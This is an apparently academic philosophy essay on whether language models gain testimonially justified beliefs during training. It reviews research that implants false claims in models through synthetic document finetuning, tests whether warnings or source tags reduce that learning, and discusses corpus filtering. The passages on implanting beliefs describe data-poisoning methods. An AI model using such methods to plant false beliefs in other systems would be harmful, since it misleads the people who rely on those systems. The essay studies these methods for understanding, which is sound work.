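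Mandelbaum (2014) defends the strong Spinozan view that people cannot think of a proposition without at first believing it. The evidence is mostly against this view and better supports the weaker claim that people often take in what they read without a separate act of acceptance, sometimes even when they know it is false.

Gilbert's critics do not show that accepting a claim takes a deliberate act, either. The distracted participants who rejected the claim that soap is edible seem to have done so automatically, so rejection may take no more of a decision than acceptance does. Whichever side is right, the lack of such an act does not set models apart from people. But the two sides imply different contrasts between a reader and a gradient update. On the critics' account, a reader can leave a sentence unjudged, and existing knowledge affects what the reader accepts from the start. If Gilbert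 is right, the reader believes everything at first but can reject some of it a moment later. Both contrasts concern how scrutiny can keep out a false claim.

### The driver and the sleeper

Suppose a driver deep in conversation passes a sign that reads "Canberra 120 km". Ten minutes later a passenger asks how far it is, and the driver answers "about a hundred", with no memory of the sign. The driver never considered whether to accept what the sign said. Most people would still call the driver's belief justified, and many would call it knowledge.

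The driver still has much in common with an attentive reader. The driver has learned from long experience that road signs are usually right, and would probably have broken off the conversation if a sign had given the distance as 12,000 kilometres. If the driver would instead have absorbed any number at all, the belief would look less secure, even though the driver would have done exactly the same things.

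A sleeper has a recording of the encyclopedia playing by the bed and wakes up believing that Canberra is Australia's capital. This may not be possible for real people, but in this example the sleeper's brain extracted the meaning of the words, and the sleeper would have believed any other sentence on the recording too. Many people will be more reluctant to call this belief justified than the driver's. The missing act can't be the reason, because the driver performed none either. Nor can the sleeper's ignorance of where the belief came from, since most people can't say where they learned that Canberra is the capital.

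The sleeper could not have doubted the recording. If a prankster had replaced it with one that named Sydney, the sleeper would have woken up believing that instead, just as readily. In the morning the sleeper regains some ability to judge the belief, and may notice that Canberra fits with remembered news reports from the parliament there. A model in pretraining is more like someone who has always been asleep, because everything it can compare a new sentence with came from the same recording.

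### Where a model might accept a claim

A single gradient update is not an acceptance, even though it happens while the text is being learned and is automatic, like Spinozan belief. A Spinozan believer represents a whole proposition as true and can reason from it straight away, whereas an update slightly changes the probabilities of individual tokens. If every update counted as an acceptance, a model trained on a batch containing one document that named Canberra as the capital of Australia and another that named Sydney would accept both claims at the same instant. Burge's principle would not cover these acceptances, since the update takes the same form whether the writer presents a sentence as true or quotes it as a mistake. An update is more like the change at a single synapse as somebody reads. Many such changes together may amount to coming to believe something.

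If acceptance is a state, we should look for it in the settled disposition that training leaves behind. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for belief that suggest what to look for. Coherence, for example, would require a model that represented Canberra as Australia's sole capital to represent as false the claim that Sydney is the capital. Models can meet this condition to different degrees. The same is true of the requirement that one method detect beliefs about different subjects, which Herrmann and Levinstein expect actual models to meet only in part. None of the conditions requires an act of acceptance or concerns how the state arose. A model could therefore meet all of them without having accepted anything in the active sense, and meeting them would not show that it had learned by testimony.

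Models' behaviour also provides evidence for such states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough for an underlying set of beliefs to predict their outputs well, which was not necessarily true of early models. The paper leaves open whether these are real beliefs, and a sceptic could accept that the predictions work while denying that the model believes anything.

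Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, which is weaker than belief, in a sense introduced by the philosopher Martin Davies. A database has explicit knowledge of a fact if it stores a statement that someone could read off. A system merely conforms to a fact if its answers happen to agree with it, perhaps because it memorised each answer separately. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. Davies requires that the system's inputs and outputs mean something, that a single internal mechanism underlie all the answers that depend on the same fact, and that the inputs concerning that fact share some property that engages the mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks would fail the last condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding relaxes it, requiring only that inputs with similar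 meanings have similar representations.

Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a small part of a model's parameters to change one fact. In one example, they changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model then stated that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Editing one memorised sentence would not have changed a related answer like this. As Budding says, the evidence is still preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected unrelated facts, and Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not have found where the model stores the fact.

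Tacit knowledge may not be enough for testimonial justification, because testimony justifies beliefs and tacit knowledge may not count as belief. English speakers, for example, follow rules of grammar that many of them lack the concepts to state. Budding mentions the objection that tacit states serve narrow purposes, such as forming grammatical sentences, while a belief can bear on anything a person is doing. This objection seems weaker for facts, since a model can state that Canberra is the capital of Australia and also use that fact in directions or a quiz. Researchers have also found that some claims they implant in models by further training behave like beliefs across many tasks.

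Psychologists rely on the same kind of evidence for people. They used the prison sentences that distracted readers recommended to infer that those readers believed a false statement, and Mikell and Powell looked for effects on implied claims. If the spread of a claim into other judgements is evidence of belief in a person, it should be some evidence of belief in a model. It may be weaker evidence for a model, because we already know that people have beliefs and only need to find out which ones.

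Post-training looks most like Cohen's policy of treating a claim as a premise. A base model might name Canberra as Australia's capital when continuing an encyclopedia article, and Sydney when continuing a comic scene about a lost tourist. After post-training, it answers a direct question as an assistant, and so treats one of these claims as a premise for what it says in its own voice. Under Cohen's distinction, people can also adopt premises they do not believe, as a lawyer may when assuming a client is innocent. Similarly, developers could train a model to play a character who insists on Sydney without removing what it had learned about Canberra.

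But a lawyer chooses to adopt the premise, whereas developers, not the model, choose the post-training examples. Post-training also mostly teaches a general way of answering, and may never mention Australia's capital. So if a model accepts that Canberra is the capital, the best candidate for that acceptance is the disposition that pretraining produced. That disposition builds up gradually, so there may be no single moment when the model accepted the claim, but few people could say when they accepted it either.

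### Must acceptance be the hearer's own doing?

Someone could agree that the model has this disposition but deny that it accepted anything, because it did nothing to acquire the disposition. When we call a belief justified, we are partly assessing the believer. We criticise people who believe a stranger too readily, and this makes sense only if believing is in some way up to them. If a blow to the head left someone believing that Canberra is Australia's capital, the belief would be true, but the person would deserve no credit for it. A gradient update seems more like the blow than like a reader's judgement, because a training program applies it to the model from outside.

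If "up to them" means voluntary, this argument rules out too much. Nobody who knows Australia well could start believing Sydney is its capital because someone offered them money. Doxastic involuntarism is the thesis that people never have direct voluntary control over their beliefs. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* argues against it by describing people who feel compelled neither to believe a claim nor to suspend judgement. Even if such people can believe at will, readers of an encyclopedia are seldom in that position, and the readers' beliefs seem no worse for it.

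A believer could instead contribute earlier, by choosing what to read. Peters discusses an argument by Neil Levy and Mandelbaum that people who know their beliefs form automatically have a duty to be careful about what they expose themselves to, for example when choosing a television channel. A model cannot meet such a duty, because developers choose its corpus. But a three-year-old doesn't choose which adults to listen to either, and still seems to learn from them.

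The blow to the head also differs from reading in a way that has nothing to do with the will, because it would have produced the same belief whatever the facts were and whatever else the person knew. We could say that a belief is a person's own if it arises from something that supports it and would weaken if they met good evidence against it. The driver's belief meets this standard, even though the driver never thought about the sign. The infatuated Quinn may accept Kevin's word deliberately, but his belief still seems defective. An act of acceptance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a well-supported belief.

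This reply requires responsiveness to reasons instead of an act of acceptance. A model might still fail to meet that requirement during pretraining, even if it can weigh evidence well when reading in context.

### What each theory requires

Reliabilists have reason to require an act of acceptance only if hearers who perform one make fewer errors. For them, the lack of such an act in a model is only a difference in how it learns. They would disagree about the sleeper who acquires a belief from a recording of a good encyclopedia. Those who consider only the speaker's reliability can credit the belief, but those who also require the hearer to filter out falsehoods cannot.

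Burge's version of anti-reductionism also requires only a state. The sleeper's belief could qualify if the sleeper understood the recording and had no stronger reason to doubt it. A model might have a suitable state, but that state would have to depend on people having presented the claim as true, not just on how often the words occur together. Goldberg and Henderson would reject the sleeper's belief because the sleeper was not watching for defeaters, and they might reject a model's state for the same reason.

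The driver meets the reductionist standard because of past experience with road signs, even without thinking about that experience at the time. The sleeper has no such reasons to trust the recording, at least before waking. Fricker comes closer to requiring the hearer to do something, but that would be assessing the speaker, which a hearer might do automatically. If a model's belief fails the reductionist standard, it fails because the model had no independent reasons to trust its sources.

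The assurance view is the only one of the four on which the missing uptake is itself a serious defect. Recognising a speaker's offer of a reason to believe takes more than ending up with the right disposition, though it need not involve a deliberate decision. The sleeper recognised no such offer, and neither does a model during a gradient update. On this view, then, what the model learns in pretraining lacks testimonial justification, however reliable its sources were.

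## Is anything checked while a text is being learned?

Someone who reads that Sydney is Australia's capital might notice that the claim clashes with what they know, that the page comes from a joke website, or that a line at the top warns of deliberate errors. Someone asleep while a recording of the same text plays would notice none of this. Researchers have begun to find out which of the two a model in training resembles by training models on false claims and varying the features that would put a careful reader on guard.

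### How much checking a hearer must do

Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) argues against the anti-reductionist thesis that hearers have a presumptive right to trust. Under this thesis, a hearer who has no defeater need not assess the speaker, and can fully defend a belief by saying "someone told me so". Fricker calls this a charter for the gullible. Competent speakers of a language know many ways in which an assertion can turn out false, and Fricker thinks they would not want to ignore that knowledge whenever someone tells them something.

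Fricker's opponents argue that hearers plainly gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker rejects the claim that hearers generally cannot confirm this. Hearers have little hope of showing that testimony as a whole is reliable, since they acquired their language and their picture of the world as infants by trusting adults. But as a local reductionist, Fricker asks only for evidence that the particular speaker is trustworthy, which hearers can sometimes get. As a first approximation, Fricker takes a speaker to be trustworthy about a claim if the claim would be true were the speaker to assert it.

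Trustworthiness in this sense has to be a fact about the speaker. A hearer who already knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can tell that a neighbour who says so is right, but has not learned it from the neighbour. Fricker therefore separates the evidence the hearer already had for or against the claim from the evidence the speaker's word adds. Models respond very differently to these two kinds of evidence.

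Hearers get some of their evidence about speakers by monitoring them for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Fricker argues that a hearer who doesn't monitor is gullible, and that only reductionism gives monitoring its proper role. Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, reply that anti-reductionists can require monitoring too. For them, it makes a hearer sensitive to defeaters and does not have to supply positive reasons for trust. Someone with a normal sense of smell can relax in a kitchen without gathering evidence that nothing is burning, because they would notice smoke. Such monitoring can be unconscious, so even the driver who took in a road sign mid-conversation may have been doing it.

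Dan Sperber and colleagues call such checks epistemic vigilance. On their view, as Michaelian summarises it in *The evolution of testimony*, people have evolved a suite of mechanisms for vigilance that help to keep communication reliable. Michaelian gives more of the credit to speakers' honesty, and research on lie detection supports him. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) argues from this research that hearers who monitor speakers end up with beliefs no more reliable, and no more sensitive to the truth, than hearers who trust blindly. According to Graham's *Deception detection research*, several prominent philosophers relied on the popular theory that liars give themselves away through visible cues, which experiments have refuted. If so, reliabilists have little reason to demand that hearers watch speakers' faces. They could still value vigilance as a deterrent, because exposing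 liars even occasionally makes lying riskier.

These doubts are about detecting lies from a speaker's manner, which an encyclopedia page doesn't have. Its readers can still compare its claims with what they already believe. Smith argues in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs* that people cannot help doing something like this, because their existing beliefs and memories always contribute to what they take from someone's word. Readers can also heed an explicit warning, even if they are bad at spotting liars. It seems fair to expect, at a minimum, that a warning any learner can understand will make some difference to what it believes.

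### Training a model on false claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how deeply a model can come to believe something false. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on machine-written documents that all support a chosen claim. They used 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were egregious claims that contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtler technical errors, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were false reports of recent events, dated either before the model's original training data ended (a golfer refusing to join a new tour in 2022) or after.

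For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a model on the mixture with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. In most experiments that model was Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model with 70 billion parameters, and each copy learned a single false claim. For comparison, they tried prompting an unmodified copy to treat the claim as true, and editing the parameters directly.

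They measured the depth of belief in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim where it is only indirectly relevant. For example, a model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, was asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the belief survives when someone tells the model to scrutinise it, asks for the errors in a text that assumes it, or argues against it over four turns of debate. The third measure uses probes to see whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

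Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and finetuning both led models to use the claims in indirectly related tasks, but prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged. Finetuned models mostly kept them and sometimes argued back, except when the claims were egregious. A model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, and found that more reasoning made almost no difference. In one case the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

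The evidence from inside the model is less clear. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes found most of them, but missed every false report of an event after the model's training data ended and three of the five false reports of earlier events. The probes' successes don't show that the model disbelieved anything, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the machine-written documents.

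Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief with a different method that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while a model processed an answer based on a false claim. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared much more strongly than usual. In copies finetuned on a false claim, they stayed weak for that claim but still appeared for other false claims. The finetuned models had apparently kept a general ability to register falsehoods but stopped applying it to the claim they had learned.

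This helps explain why finetuned claims survive challenges better than prompted ones. If a false claim is only in the prompt, the model can still compare it with what it learned before. Training on the claim makes it part of what the model would use for that comparison.

### Warnings, sources and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every training document, saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet when asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the notices and recognised the documents as false. The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to use this ability during training or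 used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

Slocum and colleagues found that belief was about equally strong whether the rewritten documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody recognisable. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not have been the cause.

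Models do respond to sources when reading in context. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when passages in a prompt conflict, models clearly prefer more credible sources. But they don't always discount an unreliable source properly, even when the prompt states how accurate it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a predictor's choice and its stated accuracy. Both moved substantially towards that choice even when the predictor was 25% accurate on four options, which is no better than guessing, and when it was 0% accurate, which means that whatever it picks is wrong.

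The plausibility of a claim mattered far more than its source. Before finetuning, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions about each claim. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in later belief on most measures, a rough estimate because there were only 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted later belief less well.

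In Fricker's terms, the model was sensitive to its earlier evidence about the claim and almost insensitive to who was asserting it. A careful reader considers both, but the model's sensitivity to earlier evidence need not be a check. Although an improbable word produces a larger update, as with Melbourne in the worked example, an implausible claim also starts from a lower probability and has to displace more of what the model has learned. This can make the claim harder to learn even if the model has not weighed any reasons for rejecting it.

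One intervention did stop the model from acquiring the beliefs. Slocum and colleagues finetuned it on chats that opened with the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed this opening text, the model no longer gave answers based on the story. Merely adding disclaimers to chats reduced belief only in egregious claims, so the chat format alone doesn't explain the result. Putting an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

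Slocum and colleagues think the updates changed the part of the model that plays roles, not its ordinary answers. But the instruction also contained the false story, so the model could predict much of each reply from the prompt and may have had less to store. Either way, the model learned to use the story under a certain instruction, much as a lawyer uses a premise during a trial.

### Learning which sources to learn from

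An earlier experiment suggests that models can learn which sources deserve attention. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random strings as aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage contained definitions, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as one in which xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two random strings, used as a tag to mark it as reliable if it fitted the answers or unreliable if it did not. If an unreliable definition linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about abc would be false of Socrates.

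The second stage introduced new aliases under both tags, with no questions or answers to show which definitions were right. Afterwards, the model answered test questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model must have learned to treat them differently in the first stage.

The effect was small, although it held up over 20 repetitions with different random strings. The gap was larger when the questions asked directly for the name behind an alias, but in that test, definitions with a third tag, new to the model, did better than those with the reliable tag. A sensible hearer would not trust a stranger more than a source with a perfect record. If the model had only learned to discount the unreliable tag, the new tag should have done about as well as the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could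 not explain the result. When they combined the two stages into one, definitions with the reliable tag did best, as expected.

They did find part of a possible mechanism. After the first stage, the gradient from a definition was better aligned with the gradients from questions about the same alias when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. An update on a reliably tagged definition would therefore tend to improve the answers more. The model could learn more from these definitions in this way without judging the source as it processed the text. In the main version of the experiment, probes could not identify an alias's tag from the model's activity, so the model probably wasn't looking up the tag when it answered either.

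*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with named sources. Two invented news outlets described the same chatbots differently, and other training examples matched one outlet more often than the other. The finetuned model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested preferences that a model already has from pretraining. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of a thousand invented people. For each person, five texts gave one version of the person's life and five gave another. When one version was in newspaper style and the other in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts the higher probability 64% of the time. It favored correctly spelled texts over poorly spelled ones 60% of the time, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In a related set of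 models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

Li and colleagues attribute these preferences to agreement between documents. They invented newspaper names and varied how many other training texts supported each newspaper's facts. When support was equal, the model showed almost no preference between the newspapers. When one newspaper had more support, the model also favoured that newspaper's claims about people whom the supporting texts had never mentioned. This resembles a track record, but it is based on agreement with other texts, so a newspaper that repeated a popular error would also benefit.

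### How both results can hold

The studies differ greatly in the amount of training. Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents that all agreed, and found that false beliefs typically emerged after between 2,000 and 10,000. A modest preference for one source can decide which claim a model favors when five texts compete with five rival texts, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The same preference may make no visible difference when thousands of new documents support one claim and none contradicts it.

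The tags and the disclaimers also differ in whether storing the marked claim helps the model predict other training documents. In the experiment with aliases, storing a definition that had the reliable tag helped the model predict the answers in other documents. Storing one that had the unreliable tag did not help, and could hurt. But a model that stores the claim about baking at 450°F can better predict thousands of other documents that make the same claim, even if every one of them carries a disclaimer that the claim is false.

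On this explanation, a warning reduces learning only if similar warnings have accompanied text that did not help predict other text. Nobody has tested this directly by training a model on many disclaimed claims that other documents contradict and then giving it new disclaimed claims. There is some evidence against the explanation. Llama 3.3 had already been pretrained on web text, where warnings such as "it is a myth that" often accompany claims that other pages contradict. If that experience teaches models to learn less from disclaimed text, the notices should have had more effect. A defender could reply that a notice about implanting beliefs in language models is very different from the warnings on ordinary pages.

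### From finetuning to pretraining

Nearly all of these experiments finetuned models that had already been pretrained. Early in pretraining, a model could not heed a disclaimer because it has not yet learned what one means. Later, it has seen far more evidence about sources than a few thousand aliases can provide, and it meets most false claims alongside true ones instead of in tens of thousands of consistent documents. A model could therefore absorb more or less from unreliable text during pretraining than during finetuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced their effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on an artificial task about numbers, but the effect was weak.

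Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched these frequencies would give the right solution half its probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors in the main experiments followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the truth. Models did slightly prefer the truth to another false rule, which corrupted only part of each solution.

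Ordinary training can apparently weaken the effect of errors that follow no pattern, without any real scrutiny. But it gives little protection against false claims that are consistent with each other, such as those in propaganda or a popular myth. These models were thousands of times smaller than current chatbots, so the figures may not apply to them.

Retracted papers offer a rough test of models trained on real text. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each article had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a model confidently repeating a finding without accounting for later corrections.

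This is weaker evidence that models ignore warnings than it first appears. A retraction notice may be missing from the corpus, or appear in it once while descriptions of the finding appear many times. Most articles are also still valid, so it was reasonable for the models to treat any given article as valid by default, and they wrongly reported a retraction for only 28 of 34,070 other articles when given titles and abstracts. Failing to identify a paper as retracted also doesn't show that a model believes what the paper said. A better test would need a corpus in which researchers knew which warnings the model had processed and which claims appeared beside them.

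### The argument from unheeded defeaters

Suppose a visitor to a town picks up a leaflet headed "Everything in this leaflet is false". The visitor understands the heading and could repeat it, but reads in the leaflet that the museum opens at nine and is convinced that it does. Hardly anyone would call this belief justified. A reductionist will say that the visitor had no good reason to trust the leaflet and an excellent reason not to. An anti-reductionist will say that the heading removed the visitor's default right to believe the leaflet.

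Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models resemble this visitor. They could recognise the notices when asked, but still absorbed most of the claims. This is a particular problem for anti-reductionists, who might otherwise be the model's best defenders. They can excuse a learner for having no independent reasons to trust its sources, as they excuse a three-year-old. But they think a learner is entitled to believe by default only when there are no defeaters, and every document here had one at the top.

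An anti-reductionist could try to argue that a failure to heed warnings undermines only beliefs based on claims that come with warnings. Encyclopedias don't put disclaimers on the sentence about Canberra, and Burge's principle requires only that there be no stronger reasons against believing it. So the model might be entitled to what it learned from that page even if it would have learned just as readily from a page about Sydney that carried a disclaimer. The case of the infatuated Quinn makes this hard to accept, because his belief seems defective even though it was true and he had no evidence against it. Goldberg and Henderson can explain the defect, because they require a hearer to be sensitive to defeaters even when there are none. On their version of anti-reductionism, a general failure to heed warnings would undermine the true beliefs along with the false ones.

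The model may also never have had the defeater in the relevant sense. A notice can remove a reader's justification only if the reader takes it in, and perhaps the model processes the words during training without recognising what they mean for the claim. We would call a person careless for missing such a notice, but that seems the wrong criticism of a model in training. If so, however, the model wasn't monitoring what it learned, and a hearer who cannot register a defeater is no better at responding to defeaters than one who registers it and believes the claim anyway.

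The better reply is that the notices partly worked. They reduced belief in egregious claims, where the model already had strong contrary knowledge, and models in other experiments learned less from sources that had proved unreliable. A model may therefore be better protected against a disclaimed page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia than against one about an obscure golfer, because it has seen so many texts that name Canberra. This limits the argument, but it also means that a warning has the least effect on unfamiliar, plausible claims, where a reader would need it most.

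Reliabilists will ask how many errors the unheeded warnings cause. A model could still form mostly true beliefs if its corpus contained few falsehoods marked as false, and developers may be able to remove some of these before training. Only reliabilists who expect the hearer to filter out falsehoods would count the failure to heed warnings against the model even if it caused few errors. They would consider this an unusually easy case, because the warnings identify the falsehoods.

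### Readers who keep retracted claims

People don't always pass this test either. The experiments by Pantazi and colleagues and by Mikell and Powell showed that false statements can influence people even after a warning. A scientist might likewise read that a paper has been retracted and still rely on its claims in a research plan.

Being common doesn't excuse these beliefs. If the scientist saw the retraction and has no other evidence for the finding, the belief is unjustified, however natural it was to keep it. By the human-case test, the model's disclaimed claims are unjustified too. It doesn't follow that everything else the model learned is unjustified, just as the scientist's lapse doesn't show that the scientist knows nothing from reading.

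We are lenient about the scientist's other beliefs because we assume that warnings usually work on people. The experiments only partly support this. Students learning invented Hopi words without interruption remembered false definitions as false more often than as true, so the labels had some effect. But the students saw each definition briefly, while Llama was trained on 40,000 documents about a single claim. Nobody knows what a person would believe about baking after reading 40,000 articles that recommended 450°F, each with a disclaimer at the top.

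People can also correct a belief later. The scientist can be reminded of the retraction, look for other evidence and drop the assumption from the plan. Slocum and colleagues gave their finetuned models something like a reminder, telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the models' belief in the false claims only slightly. The researchers did not tell the models which claim was false, so a person in the same position might also have struggled to find it, particularly if the claim fitted everything else they could remember.

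## Can the missing scrutiny be supplied elsewhere?

Three-year-olds check very little of what they hear, but the people around them do some checking for them. Parents choose the books, contradict an older brother who makes things up, and explain afterwards that an uncle was joking. If this can make up for a child's credulity, then developers' work on a corpus, or checks the model carries out after training, might make up for a model's.

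### The adults around a child

Goldberg and Henderson require hearers to watch for defeaters, so Goldberg has to explain how very young children learn anything from testimony. They are too immature to recognise a defeater, and they seem unreliable as hearers because they would believe almost anybody. Goldberg answers that the process that produces the child's belief includes the adults who decide who talks to the child and who step in when someone says something false. This larger process can be reliable and sensitive to defeaters even if the child alone is neither.

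That argument is about knowledge. Goldberg has also defended a more controversial view about justification. On this view, the process that produces a testimonial belief starts in the speaker's mind, so a careful hearer can end up with an unjustified belief because the speaker was careless. It would then be natural to count the adults' screening towards the child's justification as well as the child's knowledge.

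Critics reply that whether a belief is justified seems to depend on how the believer handles information, and that it is much less obvious why anyone else's handling of it should count. It is also unclear where to stop counting other people's contributions. Suppose a teacher once taught you which newspapers to trust. The accuracy of your beliefs about an election now depends partly on that teacher, who never told you anything about the election. If the teacher's thinking is part of the process that justifies your beliefs, many other people's thinking probably is too. Developers are in the teacher's position, since they influence what the model reads without telling it that Canberra is the capital.

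Even if Goldberg is right, it matters what the adults would do if someone told the child something false. In one household, a parent who overheard a visitor telling the child that Sydney is Australia's capital would correct the mistake. In another, nobody listens to the visitors, but none of them happens to say anything false. The two children may end up with equally accurate beliefs, but only the adults in the first household supply the sensitivity to error that the child lacks.

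### What a corpus filter removes

The early steps of a filtering pipeline have little to do with truth. *CuraWeb* (2026) starts with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of public web snapshots. Its developers extract each page's main text, dropping headers, footers and advertisements, and keep only pages that a classifier identifies as English. Removing exact duplicates leaves 41.4 billion documents, and applying a blacklist of spam and adult sites leaves 39.1 billion. Further cleaning and selection follow.

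Selection usually relies on quality scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate quality classifiers trained for English web pages, science and engineering, and computer code. For the first two, the developers dropped pages that scored below a threshold. They set no such threshold for mathematics, and they note that every filtering decision trades quality against the amount of text left to train on.

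*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines a page's "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful the page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for how well the trained model will do on benchmarks. One widely used classifier, which *GneissWeb* (2025) adopts, learned what a good page looks like from instructions with responses and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It learned to recognise pages that resemble popular posts, and such pages may be inaccurate even if the posts themselves are accurate.

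Some developers do consider truth. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes finetuning language models to score every web document for factual accuracy, grammar, depth and density of information. *Gaperon* (2025) includes factual reliability and the use of credible sources among its criteria for quality. But the classifier that applied these criteria to billions of documents processed at most 512 tokens of each and gave it a single overall rating, so good writing could presumably make up for a wrong date. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes blacklisting web domains linked to propaganda. This is the closest parallel to a parent telling a child not to listen to a particular neighbour, and it likewise excludes anything accurate that those domains publish.

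The test from the two households is whether a filter would have reacted to an error. Suppose a vandal had replaced "Canberra" with "Sydney" throughout the encyclopedia page before the developers collected it. The page would still have come from a respectable site and been written in good English, with the structure of an educational text, so most quality classifiers would have given it nearly the same score. A classifier for factual accuracy might have caught this error, since any language model capable enough for the task would have been trained on many texts about Canberra. It would be much less likely to catch a wrong date in the life of a minor painter. For most claims, then, developers resemble the parents who don't listen to the visitors but live in a fairly honest neighbourhood.

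A reliabilist can reply that it doesn't matter what developers aim for. Many of the benchmarks that define usefulness consist of questions with right answers. *Gaperon*, for instance, compares datasets partly by how well the resulting models answer science questions. Choosing pages that raise such scores should tend to favour pages with correct science, even if nobody checks them. This seems right, and it gives reliabilists a reason to put more trust in what a model learns from a filtered corpus. Such selection helps most with textbook facts, which benchmarks cover, and least with obscure claims.

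Stricter filtering has another drawback besides the loss of text. Psychologists have suggested that children may need to encounter some detectable errors to practise scepticism, and something similar may apply to models. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, argue that a model whose developers removed every unsafe or false document from the training data would not learn how to continue well from unsafe or false text. It would first encounter such text when people used it.

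### Telling the model where a text came from

Developers normally discard a page's web address before training, so the model has to infer from the text alone whether it came from an encyclopedia or a joke site. Including the address would at least give the model something to judge the source by.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put a label in front of the text in 90% of the corpus and left it out of the loss, so the model could use the label for prediction but did not learn to produce it. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine benchmarks that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion. The advantage appeared only when each test question came after five worked examples. Without the examples, the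 final scores were almost the same (46.9 and 46.7).

Labels giving each page's quality score did not speed up learning. When Fan and colleagues combined them with web addresses, the model averaged 46.1, below both the ordinary model (46.7) and the one with addresses alone (47.8). Models might still be able to use information about credibility, since nobody had rated these pages for accuracy. The scores came from a classifier that imitated another language model's ratings of how educational a page was, and the corpus's creators had already selected its pages for educational value.

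The addresses probably help because they make text easier to predict. Given a recipe site's address, for example, a model can better predict ingredients and oven temperatures. The addresses may also help it keep apart what different sites say, much as a reader remembers that a story came from a tabloid. A model could use them to scrutinize a site's claims, but the loss is the same as before and doesn't reward that use. The model can reduce the loss by learning that a certain site calls Sydney the capital of Australia, without ever treating that as a reason to doubt the site.

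### Reasoning before predicting

A careful reader thinks about a surprising claim before accepting it. Two recent methods seem to add this step to pretraining, because both have the model write out some reasoning before it predicts the next token.

In reinforcement pretraining, developed by Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), the model reasons about how a text will continue and then commits itself to a prediction. The reward is:

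reward = 1 if the prediction matches the text in the corpus, and 0 otherwise

The model makes eight attempts to predict the text at each position, and training makes the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. If a document says the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that correctly reasons that it is Canberra receives no reward.

RLP, the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, has a more graded reward. It compares the probability of the observed token after some reasoning with the probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without any:

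reward = log p(observed token, given the preceding tokens and the reasoning) − log p̄(observed token, given the preceding tokens)

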